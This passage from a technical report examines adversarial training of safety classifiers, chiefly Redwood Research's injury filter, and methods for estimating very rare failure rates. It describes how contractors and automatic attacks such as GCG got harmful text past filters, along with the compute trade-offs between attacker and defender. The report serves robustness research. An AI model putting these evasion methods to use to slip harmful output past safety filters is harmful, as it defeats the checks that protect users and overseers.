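In GPT-Red's jailbreak training, the attacker earned a higher reward when the defender's answer was closer to the most harmful answer possible. This is similar to the reward for severity that Redwood Research wished it had given its contractors. An attacker trained against an injury classifier could have a similar reward if the judge can reliably grade how severe an injury is.

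## Training on the examples: how many, in what mix, how often

Once people have labelled the adversarial examples, the developer must decide how many to mix with ordinary text, how often to repeat them and how soon to retrain the classifier. Redwood Research had a few thousand examples from contractors and rarely retrained the classifier they were attacking. Experiments on other tasks suggest that Redwood would have done better to retrain more often and perhaps use a larger model.

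### The injury project's recipe

Ziegler and colleagues started with DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 304 million parameters (adjustable weights), and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 166,210 labelled snippets. Injuries are rare in fan fiction, so the team had used handwritten rules to find likely ones. For example, the word "sliced" suggested an injury if the text also mentioned a sword and didn't mention bread. These rules helped raise the share of injurious snippets in the training data to 10%, compared with 2.4% in the ordinary test snippets.

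Every classifier trained on the same number of snippets. When the team added adversarial examples, it removed an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary ones. The final classifier trained on 147,300 ordinary snippets and 18,910 adversarial ones, about 11% of the total.

The total amount of training data was fixed, so the later classifiers didn't do better just because they had more data. But they had more injurious snippets, because adversarial examples were injurious more often than ordinary ones. The baseline trained on about 16,600 injurious snippets and the final classifier on about 21,100, of which 30% were adversarial. Some of the improvement could have come from having about a quarter more injurious snippets, whether or not they were adversarial. To check this, the team could have trained another classifier with the same number of extra injurious snippets from ordinary text.

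Harmless snippets still greatly outnumbered injurious ones, so the team upsampled the injurious snippets, repeating each up to five times. This seemed to help in a preliminary experiment, though the effect was not statistically significant. Upsampling also makes a classifier overestimate how common injuries are. If 10% of the snippets are injurious and each appears five times, injuries make up 36% of what the classifier trains on. This may be one reason an earlier version's scores were much higher than the real chance of an injury.

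The team trained the classifier on one pass through the resulting data. During training, they slightly altered the inputs, much as image researchers do, to make the classifier less sensitive to such changes. For each mix of data, they trained 25 versions with different settings and random starting points, then kept the one that missed the fewest injuries. Training each version took 12 hours on one graphics processor.

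The team worried that the ordinary snippets would outweigh the adversarial ones that people had written, so it tried including the adversarial ones another three to five times. The classifier could then see a single injurious example as many as 25 times. This had almost no effect, and neither did the custom loss functions. The team did not measure the effect of repetition carefully, but the result suggests that too little repetition wasn't the main problem.

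### Harmless at 50% but blocked at 0.18%

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* includes a quick analysis done after the paper came out. At a 50% cutoff, the classifier classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as harmless. Ziegler and colleagues report that labellers had marked 67% of those 1,513 rewrites as injurious. At that cutoff, the classifier would therefore have missed at least 98% of about 1,000 injurious rewrites.

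Yet Ziegler and colleagues also report very low false negative rates on validation sets of the same kinds of data each classifier had trained on. They measured these rates at the deployed threshold, which was 0.18% for the final classifier. The two results are compatible because most of the injurious rewrites must have scored between 0.18% and 50%. A rewrite that scores 3%, for example, counts as harmless at a 50% cutoff but as injurious at 0.18%.

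Log-odds show how much the classifier has to learn to get from one score to another. The log-odds of a score $s$ are

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

| Score | Log-odds | Loss if the snippet is injurious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.18% | −6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3% | −3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.05 |

Suppose training raises the classifier's score for an injurious rewrite from 0.1% to 3%. The filter now blocks it, but the loss is still 3.5 because the classifier gives the rewrite a 97% chance of being harmless. This is why Redwood Research said that the classifier had failed to fit the adversarial examples, even though it blocked many of them.

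Some of the validation rewrites may not have needed further training to be blocked, because the cutoff for submitting them was 5%. The final test gives better evidence that the classifier learned something, because contractors had to get below each classifier's actual threshold. The final classifier was fairly robust to the rewrites that had fooled its predecessors.

Redwood Research suspects that much of the classifier's apparent improvement came from recognising telltale signs of the contractors' rewrites, and that it didn't get much better at recognising injuries elsewhere. The tool often left unusual wording in the rewrites, such as "mummified rotting bodies" in the one about searching through rubble. A classifier could learn to flag such phrases without identifying who had been hurt.

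Even if it did, the lesson was weak. A classifier that could always recognise a rewrite but couldn't tell whether it was injurious would minimise its loss by giving every rewrite a score equal to the injurious share of the rewrites in training. That share was 62%, or 89% if each injurious rewrite appeared five times, so nearly all rewrites would score above 50%. (Redwood Research's later analysis gives 79% instead of 62%, which would make the scores higher still.) The real classifier gave nearly all of them less than 50%. It had probably learned to score certain wording and hints of injury slightly higher, which was enough to lift many rewrites over a very low threshold.

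An attacker only has to reduce the log-odds by 2.8 to bring a snippet from 3% to 0.18%, compared with 9.3 for a snippet that starts at 95%. The recorded rewrite about the rubble reduced them by 6.9 in 23 minutes. A snippet that starts at 3% should usually be much easier to get past the filter, although log-odds don't translate directly into minutes.

Redwood Research thought the fit was poor because its models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 human-written examples. The examples were also difficult, because many harmless rewrites differed only slightly from the injurious ones. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to do substantially better but still misunderstand some things that people understand.

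### Retraining after small batches

Redwood Research thought it should have retrained the classifier after each of many small batches of examples, rather than once per round, so that a tactic would stop working soon after contractors found it.

For example, suppose the classifier must train on 200 examples of failed attempts to stop a timer before it can block most new ones. If the team doesn't retrain it while contractors write 4,900 examples, the contractors could write about the timer every time, and about 4,700 of the examples would add little. If the team retrained it after every 200 examples, the contractors might need up to 25 tactics to write the same number.

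Frequent updates could also make the classifier rely less on telltale signs. Once it has learned to block text with one kind of odd wording, contractors have to write something closer to ordinary text. After enough rounds, the classifier should be unable to tell the remaining attacks from ordinary stories by style, so it would have to learn to recognise the injuries themselves. Redwood Research hoped for this but had not shown that it would happen.

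The main drawback of updating the target is that contractors find fewer examples per hour as their old tactics stop working. A developer who wants the largest possible dataset would therefore leave the target unchanged, but many of the extra examples would be repetitive. People also have to label each batch before the classifier can train on it, and a small batch may have little effect. If 62% of 200 rewrites are injurious, the developer gains 124 injurious examples for a dataset of 166,210 snippets. The developer might have to give new examples more weight, while keeping enough old ones that the classifier doesn't get worse on them.

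*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment, from 2021, that tested repeated human attack on a different task. In this task, taken from Adversarial NLI, a model judges whether a statement about a passage is correct. The researchers collected 20 rounds of examples, all about a small set of passages. In one version of the experiment, writers tried to fool a model that the researchers kept updating. In another, they wrote examples without trying to fool a model.

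On a test set put together by experts, models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on the non-adversarial ones. The researchers wrote that earlier projects, with one to three rounds, had fixed some types of error but had not necessarily made models better outside adversarial tests. The injury project's contractors attacked only four versions of the classifier, and a project that short could end before frequent updates had helped.

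Concentrating on a few passages probably helped the researchers see the effect of many rounds, but it gave the model little chance to learn about anything else. A developer training a text filter would need to vary the subject matter as well as update the target.

### How model size changes the number of rounds

Programs can run far more rounds than people can. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used automatic attacks to study classifiers built from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). The smallest was about a fortieth the size of the injury classifier, and the largest was about 46 times its size.

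The six classification tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive and choosing the less harmful of two chatbot conversations. The attacks inserted a short string of tokens, usually at the end of the text. This normally leaves the correct label unchanged, so people didn't need to check every attack. The researchers used three attack methods:

- GCG uses gradients to choose and improve the added tokens.
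- BEAST builds the string one token at a time without needing gradients, and was the weaker of the two in these experiments.
- RandomToken tries random strings until one works or it runs out of attempts.

An attack succeeded if it made the classifier mislabel a text it had previously classified correctly. The attack success rate therefore combines misses with false alarms. Getting a genuine email sent to the spam folder counts the same as getting spam into the inbox.

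Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. A larger model might have fixed some misunderstandings in Redwood Research's classifier, but these results don't suggest that size alone would have made it much more robust.

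Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training texts in each round of adversarial training, always using the latest version of the classifier. They added the results to a pool, then trained on 1,000 texts drawn from this pool and the original data. The first round used 200 attacked texts and 800 ordinary ones. From the fourth round on, each round used 800 attacked texts and 200 ordinary ones, with recent attacks and high-loss ones more likely to be included. The researchers also strengthened the attacks over time, because otherwise the attacks would have stopped finding errors.

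Up to 80% of this mix was adversarial, compared with 11% in the injury project. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, perhaps partly because an unusual string at the end of an email is easy to distinguish from ordinary writing. The injury classifier might have blocked many more harmless stories if 80% of its training data had been borderline rewrites.

On several tasks, five rounds of training, which produced only 1,000 attacked texts, cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for classifiers of all sizes. The injury project had about five times as many tool-assisted rewrites, but its task was much harder because contractors could write any story. Its classifier also faced fewer updated attacks.

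Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same attack success rate, so they were more sample-efficient. But each round took so much more compute that they used more in total. A larger model could be worth the extra computing cost to a developer who pays people for every example. A developer with free automatic labels might prefer a smaller model if it does the ordinary task well enough.

Larger models improved faster only in some respects. Those that started out more robust than smaller models kept that advantage during training but did not increase it.

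### Transfer between attacks

Training against GCG also protected classifiers of every size from BEAST and from a version of GCG that searched for twice as long as the strongest one used in training. A developer can therefore train against one strong attack and expect some protection from weaker attacks of the same general kind.

Moving the added tokens weakened the protection more. When the attack put them 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, training against attacks at the end did not reliably protect models of any size. Some of what the classifiers had learned must have depended on where the tokens were.

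By contrast, training on RandomToken helped small models more than larger ones, reducing GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models had learned a simple rule, such as distrusting unexpected text at the end, which was enough to prevent some of GCG's attacks. The larger models needed to train on more sophisticated attacks. This is similar to Redwood Research's worry about telltale signs, and it means a larger model can't make up for a weak attacker.

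### When both sides double their compute

Attackers can also spend more. If $p$ is the attack success rate and $C$ is the compute spent on the attack, Howe and colleagues found that this relationship fitted many of their results fairly well:

$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}=a\log_{10}C+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the task, the attack and the classifier. A low success rate grows roughly in proportion to $C^a$. For example, if $a$ is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who uses 100 times as much compute would succeed about 9% of the time. A developer who reports a low attack success rate should therefore also report how much effort the attackers made.

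Adversarial training makes each unit of attack compute less effective. In one test on spam, an attack that used 0.0001% as much compute as pretraining (the model's initial training on general text) succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used only 0.001% as much compute as pretraining, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

To compare the two sides, the researchers calculated how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. They plotted this against the compute spent on adversarial training, using logarithmic scales. If the line has slope $s$, then

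$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}$$

The slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size studied. If $s$ were 0.5, a developer who doubled the compute for adversarial training would raise the compute an attacker needs for the same success rate by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled their compute would then succeed more often than before. To double the compute the attacker needs, the developer would have to use four times as much. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

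Attacking can still take more compute than defending, because the slope describes how each side's compute grows, not how much it needs to begin with. The developer also trains only once, whereas the attacker's compute in this comparison is for a single text. Someone who wants to get a million spam emails through would have to repeat the attack many times, unless the same added text works on all of them. But someone who needs only one answer from a jailbroken system may be willing to use a lot of compute to get it.

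Attacks on larger models also required more compute for a given amount of defence compute. If that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, since none of the models they tested had reached that point. They add that more efficient training methods or combining several defences could also help the developer.

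### The cost of reaching 10%

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the public data from these experiments to measure how the compute needed for defence changes with model size. He registered his method before looking at the results. The main analysis covered eight Pythia spam classifiers, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each one, he added up the compute used for training and for finding attacks until a strong version of GCG succeeded no more than 10% of the time in two successive checks. The classifier also had to lose no more than two points of accuracy on ordinary emails.

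The compute needed grew in proportion to $N^{0.60}$ (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78), where $N$ is the number of parameters. The number of training examples needed fell in proportion to $N^{-0.42}$. Every Pythia model had trained on the same amount of general text, so pretraining compute grew in proportion to $N$.

The largest model analyzed was about 342 times the size of the smallest. The figures below are derived from these trends and rounded. Compute is measured in arithmetic operations.

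| | 7.6 million parameters | 2.6 billion parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | $1.4\times10^{19}$ | $4.7\times10^{21}$ | 342 times as much |
| Share needed to reach the target | 0.3% | 0.03% | One tenth |
| Compute needed to reach the target | $4\times10^{16}$ | $1.4\times10^{18}$ | About 33 times as much |
| Training examples needed | 100 (for comparison) | 9 | About one twelfth |

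The larger model needs about a twelfth as many examples, but each takes about 342 times as much compute to process, so the total compute for adversarial training rises about thirtyfold. Pretraining compute rises much faster, which makes adversarial training a smaller share of the budget. A developer who can afford to pretrain the larger model would hardly notice an extra 0.03%.

The exponent is quite uncertain because Howe and colleagues trained different model sizes differently. The smallest models had up to 60 rounds and the largest as few as five, and attacks got stronger more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this probably overstated how much training the small models needed for defense, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest sizes did share a training schedule, but they are too few to settle the question. Their exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37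 to 0.87.

The result was fairly stable across targets and tasks. The exponent was 0.58 with a 5% target and 0.47 with a 20% target. It was also below 1 on three other tasks, although on one of them the interval was too wide for a firm conclusion. But when the classifiers trained against RandomToken instead of GCG, no classifier of any size reached the 10% target. Their lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. More training may not help much if the attacks in the training data are too weak.

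Even the 10% target is far from high reliability, since attacks would fail only 90% of the time (one nine). If each attacked email had an independent 10% chance of fooling the filter, an attacker who sent 22 of them would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could also spend more compute on each email.

Three nines (99.9% reliability) would require an attack success rate of 0.1%, a hundredth of Canale's target. The exponents are similar for targets of 5% and 10%, but we can't infer from this whether the same trend continues down to 0.1%. Howe and colleagues tested each classifier on 500 attacked texts, so even one success would have given a rate of at least 0.2%.

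## Measuring very low failure rates

A test on 500 texts can't show that a classifier fails less than once in a thousand, even if it finds no failures. As classifiers improve, failures become too rare to turn up in any test a developer can afford. A developer can label far more samples, pay people to look for failures, or estimate the rate indirectly from events that are more common.

### The rule of three

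Suppose a classifier fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and a developer checks $n$ of them, chosen independently. The chance of finding no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ samples contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. After 500 texts with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million labelled samples with no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the developer would then need about 4.7 million samples.

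To reliably pass a test that allows no failures in three million inputs, a classifier needs a failure rate much lower than the target. One that fails once in two million inputs would pass only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, it could fail only about once in 30 million inputs.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, make the same point about self-driving cars. If one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of good driving, the manufacturer has to test the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying. The rule of three makes that 300 million. (The paper's appendix says that $2/p$ trials have a more than 50% chance of finding nothing, but its own formula gives 14%.)

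Text is cheaper to test than cars, but people have to label it. Redwood Research put the cost of sampling and labelling 30,000 snippets at about $10,000. At that price, three million snippets would cost about $1 million.

### Two misses out of 2,447

Ziegler and colleagues tested their four injury classifiers on 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The classifier trained with handwritten adversarial examples missed three of the injurious snippets, and each of the other classifiers missed two.

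Two misses out of 2,447 is a false negative rate of 0.08%, but chance has a large effect on such a small count. If a classifier misses $\lambda$ snippets on average in tests of this size, the probability of exactly $k$ misses is about $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$. The chance of two or fewer misses is 2.5% when $\lambda$ is 7.22, and the chance of two or more is 2.5% when $\lambda$ is 0.24. Dividing these two values of $\lambda$ by 2,447 gives a 95% interval for the false negative rate of 0.01% to 0.30%. For three misses, the interval is 0.03% to 0.36%.

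The intervals overlap almost completely, and the individual misses don't help rank the classifiers either. The misses involve only four different snippets. The baseline and paraphrase classifiers missed the same two. The final classifier, which had also trained on tool-assisted rewrites, caught one of those two but missed a snippet that the baseline had caught.

If adversarial training had halved the false negative rate from 0.08% to 0.04%, a test would have needed about 59,000 injurious snippets to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, assuming the two classifiers' misses were unrelated. Because injuries are rare in ordinary snippets, the team would have had to label about 2.4 million ordinary snippets to find that many injurious ones.

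Comparing classifiers takes fewer samples at higher thresholds, where they miss more. Ziegler and colleagues tried 20 thresholds between 0.01% and 10% and saw no meaningful difference between classifiers on ordinary text. This makes a large difference at the deployed thresholds less likely, though classifiers that do equally well at 5% could still differ at 0.18%.

### Failures per filtered output

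For someone reading the filtered generator's stories, the share of accepted sentences that are injurious matters more than the false negative rate. Measuring this share on the accepted test snippets gives a biased estimate, because the test set has one completion per prompt, whereas the filtered generator keeps drawing completions until the classifier accepts one. Prompts with a low acceptance rate are therefore underrepresented among the accepted test snippets compared with the generator's output in use.

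Suppose there are only two prompts, one about a picnic and one about a battle, and users choose them equally often. The classifier accepts 90% of picnic completions, none of which describe an injury. It accepts 10% of battle completions, and a tenth of those describe an injury. In a test with 1,000 completions of each prompt, it accepts 900 picnic completions and 100 battle completions, 10 of which describe an injury. The failure rate among accepted completions is 1% in the test, but it is 5% in use, because half the outputs come from the battle prompt and a tenth of those describe an injury.

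Ziegler and colleagues correct for this by weighting each accepted snippet by the inverse of its prompt's acceptance probability:

$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_{i\in A} w_i\,m_i}{\sum_{i\in A} w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{a_i}$$

$A$ is the set of accepted test snippets, $m_i$ is 1 if snippet $i$ is injurious and 0 if it isn't, and $a_i$ is the probability that the classifier accepts a completion of snippet $i$'s prompt. In the example, each picnic sentence has a weight of 1.11 and each battle sentence a weight of 10. The injurious snippets have a total weight of 100 out of 2,000, which gives the correct 5%.

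The team estimated $a_i$ by generating 100 new completions for each prompt.

| Classifier | Injuries missed | False negative rate (95% interval) | Failures per 100,000 filtered outputs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.08% (0.01–0.30%) | 3.0 (0–7.0) |
| + examples written by hand | 3 | 0.12% (0.03–0.36%) | 4.9 (0–10.0) |
| + automatic paraphrases | 2 | 0.08% (0.01–0.30%) | 3.4 (0–8.0) |
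| + tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 0.08% (0.01–0.30%) | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

The failure rates in the last column could easily be too low. The weights add up to roughly the number of prompts, about 100,000, so the baseline's two misses must have had a combined weight of about 3. A single miss on a prompt for which the classifier accepts one completion in 100 would have had a weight of 100, raising the estimate from about 3 failures per 100,000 to about 103.

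Ziegler and colleagues warn that their test probably left out a few misses of this kind and that their intervals are too narrow. They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test set, so the resamples can't include a kind of miss that the test set doesn't contain. A resample can leave out every miss, which is why all the intervals start at zero even though each classifier failed at least twice. The weights for the most difficult prompts are also uncertain, because 100 completions may include only one or two that the classifier accepts, or none.

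### Label errors set a floor

Suppose a filter fails on one accepted sentence in a million, but labellers wrongly mark 100 harmless sentences in a million as injurious. A very large test would find about 101 apparent failures per million. Labelling more sentences would narrow the interval around that estimate but would not correct it.

In the injury test, the labellers disagreed on 0.391% of ordinary snippets, or 3,910 per million. That is about 130 times the baseline's estimated failure rate of 30 per million. Even if the auditor settled 95% of these disagreements correctly, about 200 wrong labels per million would remain. Two labellers could also agree on a wrong label.

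Harmless text that labellers call injurious is easy to correct for, because a developer can recheck every apparent miss. Ziegler and colleagues did this and judged only one of the four snippets to be clearly injurious. In it, a character is glad not to die forgotten, and the completion adds "Not like Alex." They thought two others were probably or arguably injurious and the last counted only on a technicality. If only the clear case counted, the final classifier would have no misses and the other three would have one each, a difference still too small to rank them.

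Injuries that both the labellers and the classifier overlook are harder to correct, because the test counts them as correct acceptances. Each classifier accepted more than 70,000 snippets that labellers had marked harmless. If ten of those contained a subtle injury, the final classifier would have missed 12 injuries instead of the two the test recorded. To find them, someone would have to relabel all the accepted snippets more carefully than the original labellers did.

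### Was directed search a thousand times cheaper?

People who deliberately look for failures find them much faster than random sampling does. Redwood Research initially claimed that its tool-assisted attack was about 1,000 times cheaper than random sampling. At the baseline's failure rate of 0.003%, finding one failure by chance would require labelling about 30,000 snippets, at a cost of $10,000. A contractor using the rewriting tool found one in 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8.

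A commenter objected that this was the wrong comparison, because contractors without the tool would also find failures much faster than random sampling would. Redwood's researchers agreed and pointed to their follow-up experiment, in which unaided contractors took 20 minutes per failure. At the same hourly cost, that is about $12 per failure. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from people deliberately looking for failures, and the tool reduced the cost from $12 to $8.

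The two methods also find different failures. Random sampling finds failures in sentences the generator writes after ordinary prompts, while contractors could write almost any story. Contractors are therefore the better source of training examples, but their examples are of little use for estimating the failure rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often such sentences would come up.

### Time to break

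Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long contractors took to break each classifier. They divided the total time spent attacking a classifier by the number of rewrites that labellers confirmed as injurious. The clock stopped after five minutes of inactivity. Each day for 14 days, each contractor attacked a randomly assigned classifier without knowing which one it was. The team gave each classifier about the same amount of attack time.

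This produced much more data than random sampling. Labellers confirmed that about 1,330 of the contractors' rewrites were injurious, while random sampling found four different misses among 100,033 ordinary snippets. With that many successful attacks, the team could measure a difference between the classifiers, and found that contractors took about twice as long to break the final one as the baseline.

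Time to break depends on the attackers, their tools and the rules as well as on the classifier. Suppose a contractor spends five hours finding a trick, then writes 40 variations at ten minutes each. The average is 17.5 minutes per example, but someone who doesn't know the trick needs five hours to find it, and someone who does needs ten minutes to write an example. The average also doesn't show whether the 40 examples exploit one weakness or 40. The number of vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, a similar measure for jailbreak classifiers, also depends on who is attacking.

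Time to break also doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. A classifier that fails on one ordinary input in 100 million may still be easy to break for someone who knows what to write, while one that fails on one in 10,000 may be harder to break because its failures vary so much that attackers struggle to find a pattern.

### Turning a search into a failure rate

A directed search can give a failure rate if the developer knows how much more often it tries each input than ordinary use would. This method is called importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in ordinary use and $Q(x)$ is the probability that the search picks it, the estimated failure rate after $n$ trials is

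$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,m_i$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the search picks some kind of input 1,000 times as often as ordinary use would, each failure of that kind counts as a thousandth of a failure. The contractors' examples can't be reweighted in this way because nobody knows $Q(x)$ for a person inventing a story.

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling on two simulated agents, one driving a car and the other keeping a humanoid upright. The humanoid typically fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 random test episodes, more than it had trained on, would have had about a 7% chance of including no falls. They trained a model to predict failures using data from earlier versions of each agent, which had failed more often. To find a failure, they drew thousands of starting conditions and ran the agent on the one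 that the model predicted was most likely to cause a failure.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure with the prediction model | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate with the prediction model | 750 | 15,000 |

(The first two rows give medians over five agents. An estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.)

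The model made finding a failure 198 and 3,100 times as efficient, but made estimating the failure rate only 14 and 34 times as efficient. A search for a failure can concentrate on the most dangerous conditions, while an accurate estimate requires samples of every kind of failure.

The method assumes that earlier versions fail in similar ways to the final one. This is risky after adversarial training, which is meant to remove the failures that earlier versions had. In one humanoid test, the researchers replayed every starting condition that had led to a fall in training and found no failures, although the agent still fell from others. The injury project gives the assumption some support, because most rewrites that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones. In that project, though, a person would have to check every injury, whereas a simulator can detect a fall automatically.

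*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to search for harmful answers to a fixed query. The researchers alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and reweight the answers using the exact probabilities that both versions assign to them. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which keeps the samples closer to what it would write and makes the estimate less noisy.

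This method might suit the injury filter, since its generator also gives the probability of every sentence. A developer could alter the generator to produce more violent sentences, then have people label only those that the classifier accepts. But if the altered generator described stabbings and rarely hinted at a death, the estimate would probably leave out most of the classifier's failures.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

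Ziegler and colleagues suggested adaptive multilevel splitting for measuring very reliable classifiers. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied this method to neural networks. It requires a continuous score $s(x)$ that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure and reaches 0 when the failure occurs. The probability of a failure is then a product of larger probabilities:

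$$P(s\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

The levels $L_k$ rise from minus infinity to 0. The program draws, say, 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 10% with the highest scores. It copies these until it has 10,000 again, then makes many small random changes to each copy. It rejects any change that takes the score below the current level, and accepts or rejects the others so that the copies stay representative of ordinary inputs above that level. Then it again keeps the top 10%. If it reaches a failure after six such steps, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

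Webb and colleagues tried this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. They checked 500 properties of the network, 172 of which had at least one known violation. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Random sampling with ten billion samples took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest violations.

A suitable score is hard to find for the injury classifier. The classifier's own score isn't enough, because the text it scores as safest is mostly harmless. The search would also need a score for how clearly a sentence describes an injury. With Webb and colleagues' settings, it would have to evaluate about ten million changed inputs at every step, which is too many for people to judge. Another model could judge them, but the result would then depend on that model's mistakes.

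The method could also miss a failure if similar inputs don't score as close to failing. For instance, a sentence might fool the classifier only in one exact wording, and the scores of similar wordings would then not guide the search toward it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that even an accurate estimate may not be much use against a deliberate attacker, who can choose an input that would almost never occur by chance.

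### Estimating from a model's activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate a failure rate without having to find a failing input. They estimated how often small language models would predict a particular next token after random text. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

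Two of their methods used importance sampling. Another, called quadratic logit decomposition, recorded the model's internal activations just before it chose a token and split each record into two parts. It then combined the first part of every record with the second part of every other, turning 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the rare token. The method gives the right answer if the two parts are independent, which the researchers assumed.

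Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but Wu and Hilton were interested in activation-based estimates because some failures are practically impossible to find by search. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate how often that hash would occur by treating the outputs as random. Wu and Hilton also point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from inputs on which the model fails. Training the model to lower an activation-based estimate instead could reduce failures that no search had found.

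In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) question how Wu and Hilton compared the methods. Importance sampling often found no suitable inputs for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using true probabilities that a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu instead used an error measure that handles zeros without this adjustment.

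Another new method is a version of multilevel splitting that changes a model's activations instead of its text. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did better or about equally well when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, and worse when underestimates were penalized much more. A developer worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer quadratic logit decomposition because it tends to overestimate.

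Both studies used models with at most four layers and random text made of independent tokens, so it isn't clear whether the results apply to a full-sized classifier reading ordinary prose. Splitting may also find activations that no text could produce. The methods are hard to check because the "true" probabilities came from 4.3 billion random samples, in which a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times.

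### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with queries that rarely produce a bad answer. For each query, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model's answer will be harmful, then use the ten highest probabilities in the test to predict the highest one among many more queries. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

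$$-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)\approx \alpha\ln n+\beta$$

and fit the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to those ten queries. This form comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations.

Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer with probability $10^{-8}$, and the worst in 1,000 does so with probability $10^{-4}$. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no harmful answers, but a larger deployment would include queries that produce them fairly often.

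In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's responses. With only ten points, one unusual query can also change the forecast considerably, and the worst failures may be of a kind the test didn't include.

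A developer could try something similar with a classifier by extrapolating from the lowest scores it gives to injurious text to estimate how often such text would score below the threshold. With 2,447 injurious snippets, this would use near misses, which counting the two failures ignores. But harmless snippets that labellers had wrongly marked injurious would tend to have the lowest scores, so a few bad labels could determine most of the estimate.

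## Which failures the injury classifier's training removed

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to fool Redwood Research's injury classifier, but the classifier failed about as often as before on ordinary stories. Researchers could still get an explicit description of a death past it within about an hour.

### Twice as long per failure

Ziegler and colleagues had contractors use the rewriting tool to attack all four classifiers, from the baseline to the final one, which was trained on handwritten examples, paraphrases and tool-assisted rewrites. Each contractor spent at least three days on each classifier. In a smaller experiment, contractors attacked the baseline and the final classifier without the tool.

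| Measure (95% interval) | Baseline | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
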